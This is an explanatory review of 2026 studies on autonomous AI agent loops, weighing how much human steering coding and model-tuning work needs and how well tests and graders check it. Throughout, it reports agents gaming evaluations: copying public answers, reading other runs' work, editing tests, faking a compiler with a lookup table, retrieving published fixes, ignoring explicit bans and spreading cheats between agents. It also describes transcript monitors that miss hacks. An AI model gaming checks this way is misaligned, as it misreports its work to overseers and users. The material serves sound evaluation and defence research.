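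1. Score the final program on data the loop never touches, and report the gap for each run.
2. Keep the correct answers out of failure reports.
3. Give every run a fresh copy of the files, with no access to other runs. One Codex run had read a Claude run's unfinished solution through their shared version history.
4. Check the agent's own memory and settings for information that passes between runs. Claude twice saved notes, unasked, for "future runs on this repo".
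5. Report each part of the score separately, and write down predictions before the experiment.

The researchers threw out the contaminated runs from the second study and repeated them. Both agents declined to fit one recording because its label looked wrong, and a person checked the label and confirmed the error.

### How pressure from a user changes behaviour

Two agents on one task can't show how common this behaviour is. Chen and colleagues built AgentPressureBench from 34 Kaggle-style tasks with tables, text and images. As in their census experiment, the agent can open the answers to the public test but not the private one. After each round, a scripted user reports the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

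Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, making 1,326 runs. A judge model found exploitation in 403 of them, or 30%, with at least one case on every task. In most of these cases, the agent copied the public answers or trained on them. People checked a sample, and the judge matched their majority verdict 92% of the time. Most of its mistakes were missed cases, so 403 is probably an undercount.

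More capable agents exploited the score more often. The rank correlation between an agent's private-test performance and its exploitation rate was 0.77 over the first five rounds and 0.72 over all 30. However, the 13 agents come from only four model families. The GPT agents exploited the score in 61% of runs and the Claude agents in 27%, while the Llama and DeepSeek agents rarely did. The correlation may partly reflect how each company trains its models.

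To study pressure, Chen and colleagues ran four of the agents once on each of three tasks for each style of message, giving 12 runs per style. On average, the first exploit came in round 19.67 with mild encouragement, round 4.08 with insistent demands for a higher score, and round 12.17 with abusive messages, so harsher pressure did not always bring earlier cheating.

A test of prompts used the same four agents and three tasks. With the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the public answers. With a reminder to treat those answers as held-out test data, nine did. With an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, only one did. The reported fall from 100% to 8.3% is far too large to be chance, but with only 12 runs per prompt, the true rate under the ban could still be as high as about 35%.

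The wording of the rule matters. After reading the softer reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them straight into its submission.

### Loopholes in NIST's agent evaluations

Evaluations have loopholes even when nobody is pressuring the agent. CAISI searched the logs of its own evaluations and, in findings published in 2025, sorted the cheating it found into two types. In solution contamination, an agent finds information it shouldn't have, such as a published solution. In grader gaming, the agent's work satisfies the automatic grader without solving the problem.

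On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from past competitions, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 found some of the answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up how programmers had later fixed the bug, and o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have solved the real problem. In another set of security tasks, several models produced the required effect on a server without using the weakness the task was about.

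Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a secret answer on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Some agents altered the software tests, which had no effect because the grading system restored the originals. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore reflect effective safeguards rather than agents that don't try to cheat. CAISI's logs come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be used to estimate how often current models cheat.

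The instructions were partly at fault. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions. On another benchmark, a rule against seeking "any additional information" was so broad that it barred agents from inspecting the software's source code, which human experts routinely do.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many loops now use several agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how this affects cheating, with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Every prompt included instructions not to write code for particular test inputs and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task.

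When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

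Catching cheats did not fully prevent later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the shared record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may work as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that passes. A rejected cheat still shows them the method, so deleting it from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

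Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early. In one experiment, a single planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

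Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Model rankings may depend on the set-up, though. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did in a study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). Hu and colleagues also found that hacked solutions can survive when a system combines candidates from several agents.

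These rates don't measure how often cheating would start in an ordinary hill-climbing loop, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and the agents had no honest way to pass. But a loop's log of kept changes is much like Vaid's record of accepted work, so one accepted hack could influence every later candidate.

### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | What a person does |
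|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only grader | Changes to the scoring code | Stored answers and shortcuts in the data | Sets it up before the loop starts |
| Hidden answers | Copying the answers or training on them | Overfitting, and flaws common to both sets of tasks | Splits the data and runs the final test |
| Transcript review | Hacks that the reviewer spots | Hacks that the reviewer misses | Checks flagged and disputed cases |
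| Explicit ban | Many uses of a shortcut that the rule names | Shortcuts nobody foresaw, and agents that ignore the rule | Writes and updates the rules |

In Atinafu and Cohen's ordinary runs, agents changed the scoring code in about half of the episodes, but a locked grader stopped those changes from affecting the score. The study used small, old models and counted any edit to the evaluation script, so the rate may be a poor guide to how today's agents behave. A more useful result comes from a scripted attacker that tried both to change the grader and to read the test data. It succeeded in every episode when only one of the two was locked, and in none when both were.

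Locking files can't remove a shortcut from the data. The grader in BAITBENCH was read-only, but the same customers or devices might appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent could then look up a customer's earlier values instead of learning a rule that works for new customers. Judge models classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, but their instructions counted ordinary optimisation that ended up relying on the shortcut, so this figure includes some unintentional overfitting.

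An explicit warning about leaked, duplicated and overlapping data lowered the rate in BAITBENCH only from 60.2% to 54.0%, far less than the ban in AgentPressureBench. The ban probably worked better because "do not use these answers" leaves little to interpret. An agent that finds two records for the same customer has to judge whether using the earlier one is fair, and in many real projects it would be. Other signals can also outweigh a ban. All of Vaid's agents were given one, and most ignored it after seeing an example of cheating that had been accepted.

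Prasad and colleagues found no cheating when they ran Karpathy's original autoresearch with five agents, even when they added pressure and set impossible targets. They credit its clear instructions and strict routine, and suggest that having many small, legitimate changes to try may also make cheating less likely. In a small trial on another task, an instruction to log every experiment seemed to end cheating, which fell from two runs in three to none. But the agents in BAITBENCH had a similar instruction and still cheated more than half the time.

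Transcript review can catch hacks that the score doesn't reveal, but current reviewers miss many of them. Li and colleagues collected 169 transcripts that each contained a hack, with a median of 264 commands, of which only one was part of the hack. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands in an average transcript, and 70% of the commands it flagged were correct. A model had inserted artificial hacks into about three-quarters of the transcripts. Because every transcript contained a hack, the test can't show how often a reviewer would wrongly flag a run without one.

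CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that averages the verdicts of several reviewer models. CAISI staff then confirmed every successful cheat by hand. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that its reviewer models were more reliable when they could see the intended solution. Seeing the solution helps when the task is a bug with a known fix, but hill-climbing on a model has no intended solution.

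People can do most of this work without watching the loop overnight. They can lock files and hide answers before it starts, and inspect the winner when it ends. The inspection is harder to delegate, because what counts as a fair method depends on what the team wants. In the Quran study, a short script counted the verse numbers in each final program, but it counted legitimate chapter boundaries and memorised answers in the same way, so somebody had to read the code to tell them apart.

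## Are coding tasks with a goal really easier to leave alone?

Programmers can often leave a coding agent alone because tests check much of its work, and the agent can stop when they all pass. Tests are quick and usually repeatable, and they can give an agent more information than a model's score does. Five minutes of training in Karpathy's loop gives one number, whereas a suite of 60 tests gives 60 results, each tied to a particular feature.

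All of this depends on how well the tests match what the user wants, and several studies from 2026 suggest that the match is often poor.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei gives a general reason to expect AI to do well where checking is easy. He starts from the fact that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Filling in a sudoku takes a long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, such as inventing a diet, which takes a moment, while finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

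Wei then proposes what he calls verifier's law. The easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
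5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

The law is about training a model, not about how much help an agent needs while it works. The two are connected, though, because a check that can reward a model during training can also alert a working agent to a mistake. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei says, a benchmark that was hard to grade would struggle to become popular, which leaves few such benchmarks for comparison.

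Coding tasks often meet the conditions only because somebody has prepared them. Wei points out that reading code to check it is tedious, but that a good set of tests makes checking quick.

The five conditions also don't separate coding tasks from work on models. Karpathy's loop comes close to meeting all of them, although each check takes minutes instead of seconds. The coding task "Make this failing test pass" doesn't meet the fifth, because one test can only pass or fail. Wei's best example of the law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that hill-climbs by repeatedly proposing solutions to a problem and building on those that score well. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

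Wei observes that AlphaEvolve can overfit to the hexagon problem without doing any harm, because nobody needs the solution to work on other problems. But a model has to answer questions that aren't in its evaluation, and most software likewise has to handle inputs that aren't in its tests.

### Thirty programs with hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a set of tests can miss. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Each task has three parts:

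- The specification describes in plain language what the program must do. It also says that people will use the features in combination.
- The visible tests check the features one at a time. The agent can use them to improve its program.
- The held-out tests combine the same features. The agent never sees them.

For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in one query. It adds no requirement that is missing from the specification, and the reference program passes every test of both kinds. The gap is then

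gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents worked in loops, including one modelled on autoresearch. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the held-out tests. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with each of the three search methods Zhao and colleagues tried.

The largest gaps were in the largest programs. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks with under 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points for those with over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. But size is only a rough guide to the risk, since it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

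Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which stretches the term. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. One agent building a database wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

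An imperfect program would show some gap even if the agent hadn't gamed the tests. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time. A test that needs four features to work at once will pass only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), which gives a gap of 14 points. The agents also had little time to write such large programs, since the searches typically finished in two to four hours. The gap is still a problem for anyone who has left the agent alone, because the visible tests gave the agent no reason to keep working.

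A few agents did cheat, and one case shows how a loop can make this worse. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It first wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a fake compiler that only looked them up. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it because its visible score was higher. Until every test passes, an agent that tries to raise the share that pass is hill-climbing on a metric like any other.

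Writing more visible tests had mixed results as a remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests on code whose parts depended heavily on each other. On several other tasks, the extra tests made almost no difference. They seem to help when the agent could have done the work but had no sign that it was needed.

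These results fit poorly with the view that agents need more watching when they improve models than when they write code. When Bertran and colleagues' agents improved models, development and held-out scores stayed close together. In SpecBench, agents coding to a written specification left gaps of tens of points between the two. The comparison is loose, because Bertran and colleagues held out examples of the same kind as the development examples, while SpecBench's held-out tests are deliberately more demanding. Still, a passing test suite can mislead an agent at least as badly as a model's metric can.

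### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Tests written by professional programmers have caused trouble too. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each problem, an agent has to resolve an issue that programmers have already resolved, and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

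In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it no longer trusted the benchmark's results. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so a higher score could reflect memory instead of skill. Epoch AI, a research group, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

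OpenAI explained in a later audit how a sound project can have unsuitable tests. Programmers usually write tests to check the particular change they are making, so the tests may reject a different change that solves the same problem. An agent working alone would then have correct code, a failing test and an instruction to make the test pass. Vaid's experiments used a faulty test of this sort, and some agents cheated to pass it.

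OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a model can pass its tasks by looking up the known fix. Naman Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Another agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged whether the model had worked out each fix or found it. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's own version history.

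Cursor then removed the version history, blocked most internet access and ran the evaluation again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. In the audit, Opus had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions had no other effect, Opus could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

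The missing points still matter to anyone who uses the score to choose between models. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points under the restrictions. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but lower under the restrictions.

Jain found larger gaps in newer Claude models than in older ones, but Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. The two studies probably capture different faults. Most of the gap in SpecBench comes from features that fail to work together, and stronger models are better at avoiding this, but they are also better at finding published answers. As models improve, people may therefore need to check less for incomplete work and more for shortcuts. Jain also notes that attempts to cheat became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping,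 a standard instruction in optimisation loops.

Much of this evidence applies more to benchmarks than to everyday programming. A new bug has no published fix for the agent to retrieve, and if one existed, most programmers would be glad for the agent to find it.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A more practical test is whether a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go in, would accept an agent's work. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests.

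Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review changes written by people and adjusted the results for this inconsistency. According to a summary on daily.dev, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score. Their reasons for rejecting code included poor quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do its main job.

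The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change after reading the reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. It concludes that benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are without human feedback or better prompting, which suggests that agents often still need steering after their code passes the tests.

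Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) attempts to measure this with much newer models. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but are less good at inferring what a user wants from a short request. Its benchmark therefore grades whether a project could accept the code, using criteria written by the maintainers of real projects. Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

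One group of criteria covers thoroughness. Suppose a user reports a bug in one part of a program, and a similar part nearby has the same bug. A thorough programmer would fix both. An agent told to "make this failing test pass" could fix only the first and stop once the test passes.

When Cognition published the benchmark in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Each score is a weighted total over many criteria, so these results don't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the models' work. The benchmark's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers normally apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in those accepted changes.

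More than 20 developers built the benchmark, each spending over 40 hours per task on projects they already knew well. Most teams wouldn't spend a working week building a check for one piece of code, so they either accept a weaker check or read the code themselves.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Benchmarks can't show how often people step in during real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, includes figures from the company's own research staff and says that "agents still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on complex tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) incorrectly described that range as the time the agents took.

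In November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents succeed with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, March | 13% |
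| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models, August to October | 25% |

In October, 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks did not succeed unaided, but some of them may have succeeded after a researcher helped.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and counted only the tasks where the agent could tell. Leaving out the uncertain ones makes the estimates more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the tasks that are hardest to leave alone. For example, if a researcher asks for better explanations and nobody can tell whether the model improved, the task may not appear in the figures. OpenAI used an updated method in November, so it isn't safe to combine the earlier intervention rate with the later success rates.

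The rise from 23% to 46% also doesn't mean that agents became twice as good. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. For example, if an agent completes 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, increasing routine tasks from 5% to 43% of its work would raise its overall success rate from 23% to 46% with no change in ability.

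Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were increasingly handing over longer and higher-level work. Both effects may be present, and the published rates don't show which is larger.

The last two rows of the table come closest to comparing work on models with ordinary coding, and they go against the usual claim that coding needs less steering. Agents needed help far less often with monitoring a training run than with writing software to serve a finished model. But monitoring differs from hill-climbing because an agent watching for a crash or a sudden jump in the loss has a fairly clear job and doesn't have to decide whether one model is better than another. The two kinds of task may also differ in length and difficulty.

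Neither OpenAI's figures nor the other studies in this comparison directly measure how much steering the same agents need on coding and hill-climbing tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI's intervention rate measures how often agents get help, but it combines many kinds of research tasks and doesn't separate correcting an agent's mistake from answering its question or changing the goal.

### Performance engineering

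Performance engineering, the work of making software faster, is both coding and hill-climbing. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which an agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. This part checks whether two networks have the same structure. A hidden grader first compares the new code's answers with the original's on many kinds of network. It then times the new code on random networks with 300 nodes, where the code must be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original on average.

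The figure of 5,000 determines when the task is finished. If the instructions had said "as fast as possible", the agent would have been hill-climbing, but it would have written the same sort of code and faced the same checks. The only extra steering would have been deciding when to stop, and a time limit could have done that.

This task is fairly safe to leave alone because the grader can detect wrong answers and a 5,000-fold gain is far larger than any timing noise. But every node in the timed networks has exactly five connections, so a program could pass the check without being much faster on networks of other shapes.

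METR's agents also did performance engineering with a fixed target when they sped up the training of a small language model. But that task had a weaker check and needed more human judgement, because the gains were small enough to need retesting and an expert had to decide which changes were legitimate.

The strength of the check can therefore vary as much within coding or within model work as it does between them:

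| | Strong check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Speed up a library without changing its answers | Build a database, with tests for one feature at a time |
| Improving a model | Predict text better after five minutes of training | Explain things better, according to a judge model that favours long answers |

The evidence fits this division better than one between code and models. Leaving an agent alone with a weak check is similarly risky in either row.

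Software does keep an advantage, because its tests are often requirements themselves. A database still has to join two tables however many times an agent has run the test for it. A question in a development set matters mainly as evidence of how the model will answer other questions, and it becomes weaker evidence each time a loop uses it to choose between candidates. Software projects also tend to accumulate tests over the years, as Shopify's Liquid had with its 974. An agent can use those tests without anyone writing new ones, although they cover only what earlier programmers thought to check.

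## What do people add when they steer a loop?

If agents have trouble mainly where the check is weak, human direction should help most there too. Ordinary reports of a loop can't confirm this, because each describes one project with one mix of human and automatic direction, and nobody knows how the same loop would have done with less human direction. The researcher's prompt in the SmolLM2 study was a single case, and OpenAI's intervention rates don't show what the interventions achieved.

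Some studies from 2026 come closer to an answer. Amazon followed two loops for twelve weeks and recorded where they went wrong, and other researchers varied how much direction an agent received.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes using Karpathy's method on two parts of Amazon's system for recommending books. The agents ran more than 220 experiments.

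The retrieval system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers and recommends books whose lists are similar. Its metric, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to one they bought. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four engineer-weeks of tuning by hand. Each of the agent's experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

The clustering system sorts books into broad groups and then into finer ones. An experiment took between 6 and 52 minutes on one GPU and cost about 1/760 as much as an experiment on the retrieval system.

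Chandran and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

| Failure | Retrieval system (over 60 experiments) | Clustering system (over 150 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, time-outs and similar faults | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst run |
| Retesting something that had already failed | About 5 cases | At least 6 cases |
| Making small changes to an exhausted idea | At least 5 experiments | At least 5 experiments |
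| Ignoring what an experiment costs | Compute wasted with each crash | 10 experiments on one unproductive idea |
| Pursuing the metric without questioning it | Not applicable, with only one metric | None of 15 runs met all three criteria |

The rows use different units, and the 37% comes from the worst of 15 runs, so the table can't show which failure was most common.

Catching some of these failures took attention but very little judgement. In the worst run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator couldn't process a batch ten times larger than usual within its ten-minute limit. A person eventually stepped in, but an alarm set to go off after two identical failures would have been quicker. In another case, the agent's instruction file included a warning that training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, caused overfitting, and an instruction not to test it again. The agent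 tested it at least six times. The only models Chandran and colleagues name are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are now several versions old, so newer agents may repeat themselves less.

### A shelf for every book

Pursuing a bad metric was harder to fix. The clustering system's main score was

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity between books in the same group, from the broadest level to the finest. A setting called the codebook size controls how many groups the model can create. The agent discovered that a larger codebook raises the score. With more groups, each one holds fewer books, and the few that remain together are more alike. At the deeper levels, groups shrank to a single book. A library with a separate shelf for every book would be perfectly consistent, but nobody could browse it.

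The researchers responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether the groups were usable. They judged the results by coherence, genre purity (how far each group keeps to one genre) and median group size. No run met all three criteria. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the criteria is built into the problem and that tuning would not remove it. A researcher worked around the conflict by designing a fixed processing step that runs after the model.

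Their conclusion is plausible, but 150 unsuccessful experiments don't prove it, and some of those took place before a researcher had made genre purity a goal. The agent was also allowed to change only the model's settings and design, so it could not have added a step outside the model. Its failure to find the eventual solution may reflect this restriction as much as its judgement.

### Who changed direction

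In the clustering system, a researcher set a new direction between runs by rewriting the instruction file:

| Phase | Source of the direction | Best coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Engineers, after two or three days of tuning | 0.348 |
| 1 | The agent, exploring model designs | 0.691 |
| 2 | A researcher, who added more books and the genre-purity goal | 0.692 |
| 3 | A researcher, who switched to data about the books' content alone | 0.633 |
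| 4 | A researcher, who combined content with customers' behaviour | 0.735 |

The agent achieved 89% of the total rise in score before anybody redirected it. The researcher's next changes first left the score flat, then lowered it, then raised it to its highest point. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the genre-purity goal ruled out enlarging the codebook, which had been an easy way to raise the score. Chandran and colleagues also count the third phase as useful, because it showed that content alone was not enough.

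In the retrieval system, a critic agent redirected the work, but only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It then suggested a different approach in two to five sentences. During one stall, it attributed the problem to the input data rather than the model, and told the main agent to describe each book by the books that customers bought alongside it. Recall rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in the next three experiments, and later work on the same idea reached 6.90%. Another agent repaired code before it ran. On its first use, it fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours.

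Chandran and colleagues credit these helpers with much of the progress. The main agent reached 4.17% alone, 5.48% with the code-fixing agent, and 6.90% with the critic as well. But they added the helpers one after another in a single campaign, so each new arrangement started from everything found before it. They acknowledge that the extra experiments may explain some of the gain. The critic also ran on Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the Sonnet 4.6 that designed the experiments, and a stronger main agent might have had the same idea without a critic.

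The headline 1.82-fold improvement over the hand-tuned system comes from the best of 11 dates on which Amazon tested the final model against customers' purchases. Average recall over all 11 dates was 6.18%, a 1.63-fold improvement. That is still a large gain, but the choice of date matters more when estimating how much of the gain came from the critic. If the earlier 5.48% came from a typical date, recall rose by 0.7 percentage points after the critic was added, half the 1.4-point rise calculated from the best date. No one had yet checked either system's metric against what customers did when they saw the recommendations.

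The main agent also changed direction once without being asked. Only about 17% of the books had any record of customers buying them alongside others, and the hand-tuned system left out the rest. While testing something unrelated, the agent noticed the gap and built a way to place the missing books by their text. It could do this because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

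Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks. The estimate doesn't subtract the time people spent writing instructions, checking results and fixing the metric, so the study shows what kind of steering people did but not how much work it was.

### One sentence or a full specification

Amazon's researchers stepped in whenever they thought it necessary, so the effect of their interventions is hard to measure. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the direction their agent received. The agent, running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had to build a benchmark of ten research tasks and revise it ten times. This tests one part of steering, deciding what to measure and how.

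After each revision, other agents attempted the tasks, and a low score meant that the benchmark was hard. An agent that only wants low scores could make its tasks impossible, so a judge model also checked each version for faults such as leaked answers, and the loop could build only on versions that passed. Li and colleagues compared three amounts of direction at the start. The agent received no direction, one sentence about what to test, or a detailed specification with a hand-picked collection of sources. One of the benchmarks tested whether an agent can tell if an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's complaint:

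| Agent attempting the tasks (a lower score means a harder benchmark) | No direction | One sentence | Detailed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 84 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron, which the loop did not use for feedback | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, tested only at the end | 98.0 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction made little difference to three of the four scores, while detailed direction greatly lowered all four. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, Opus 5's score fell much less, from 90.7 with one sentence to 84.4 with detailed direction.

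There was only one run for each amount of direction. All four agents attempted the same ten tasks, so their agreement shows that those tasks were hard but doesn't show that another person's specification would work as well. The run with no direction also had no assigned subject, so it is only loosely comparable to the others, and the hand-picked sources may have mattered more than the instructions. Muse Spark itself judged the quality.

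Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a third benchmark, which asks agents to fix bugs that make training worse without causing an error. After five revisions, Muse Spark still scored above 92. They split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent building the benchmark to set jobs that last several hours, build each task from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the program behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from that branch, compared with 88.1 for the branch that continued alone. Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively.

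The two runs were identical before the split, so this is good evidence that the instructions helped, though it is again a single pair of runs. All three instructions were about how to build the tasks, and the subject stayed the same. The person supplied technical experience that the agent had failed to apply.

### From one failure to a general fix

The team behind goose, a coding agent, gives people a similarly narrow job. According to *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026), the team runs Terminal-Bench and looks for tasks where one harness succeeded and another failed. Goose compares the two logs and explains the difference. A person reads several of these explanations, decides what they have in common, and asks goose to build a general improvement. The team worries that without this step an agent would write separate instructions for every task, which would raise the score without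 helping anyone else.

In one case, goose kept exploring after it had enough information to finish, until it ran out of turns. The team responded by telling goose how many turns it had used, which should help in ordinary conversations too. In another case, goose was examining a picture with a programming library instead of looking at it. From the comparison, the team discovered that they had accidentally deleted the tool for opening images from disk.

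The team usually tests with a mid-range model, Claude Sonnet, because a stronger one would leave fewer failures to learn from. Its account gives no scores and no comparison with a loop without the human step. The agent also did much of the diagnosis in both cases, as Cline's agent did when it traced a failed task to the @ sign. The team could test whether an agent can also draw the general lesson by letting it propose one and trying the result on new tasks.

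### One researcher's taste in a database

Some teams try to add human judgement to a loop without a human present. For *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) interviewed one researcher and stored that person's preferences and reasoning in a database called kkanbu. Their agents were training a simulated four-legged robot to walk through an obstacle field. Before deciding what to read, test or analyse next, an agent could query kkanbu and get an answer in the researcher's voice.

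Zhang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without kkanbu on 11 lines of research. The score averaged how often the robot reached its goal, giving more weight to crowded fields. In both versions, agents had to write down a prediction and the result that would disprove it before each experiment.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses disproved, of those tested to the end | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
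| Best newly trained robot controller | 88.5 ± 2.4 | 91.0 ± 1.5 |
| Experiments on adapting a finished controller | 5 | 0 |

The stored judgement did not improve the scores of trained controllers. The best controller came from the version without kkanbu, where two failed experiments led the agent to discover that the expert the robot was imitating never stepped sideways, so the robot couldn't learn to. The agent generated new demonstrations with sidesteps, and the score rose 12 points above where that line of experiments had started.

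With kkanbu, the agents searched more widely. Only they tried to improve a controller after training, and one attempt, a filter that slows the robot before a collision, raised the score from 87.5 to 92.4. That was the highest score in the study, although the agents had picked the best of five filter settings on the same fields that produced it. The difference in breadth could also be partly luck. If the five post-training experiments had been spread at random among all 79, they would all have landed in the larger group about 5% of the time.

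Kkanbu's other advantage was that lessons from one line of research reached the others. Without that sharing, agents in seven lines each found the same fault in the training data before one of them acted on it. A shared log of results might have prevented this just as well, without relying on anyone's taste.

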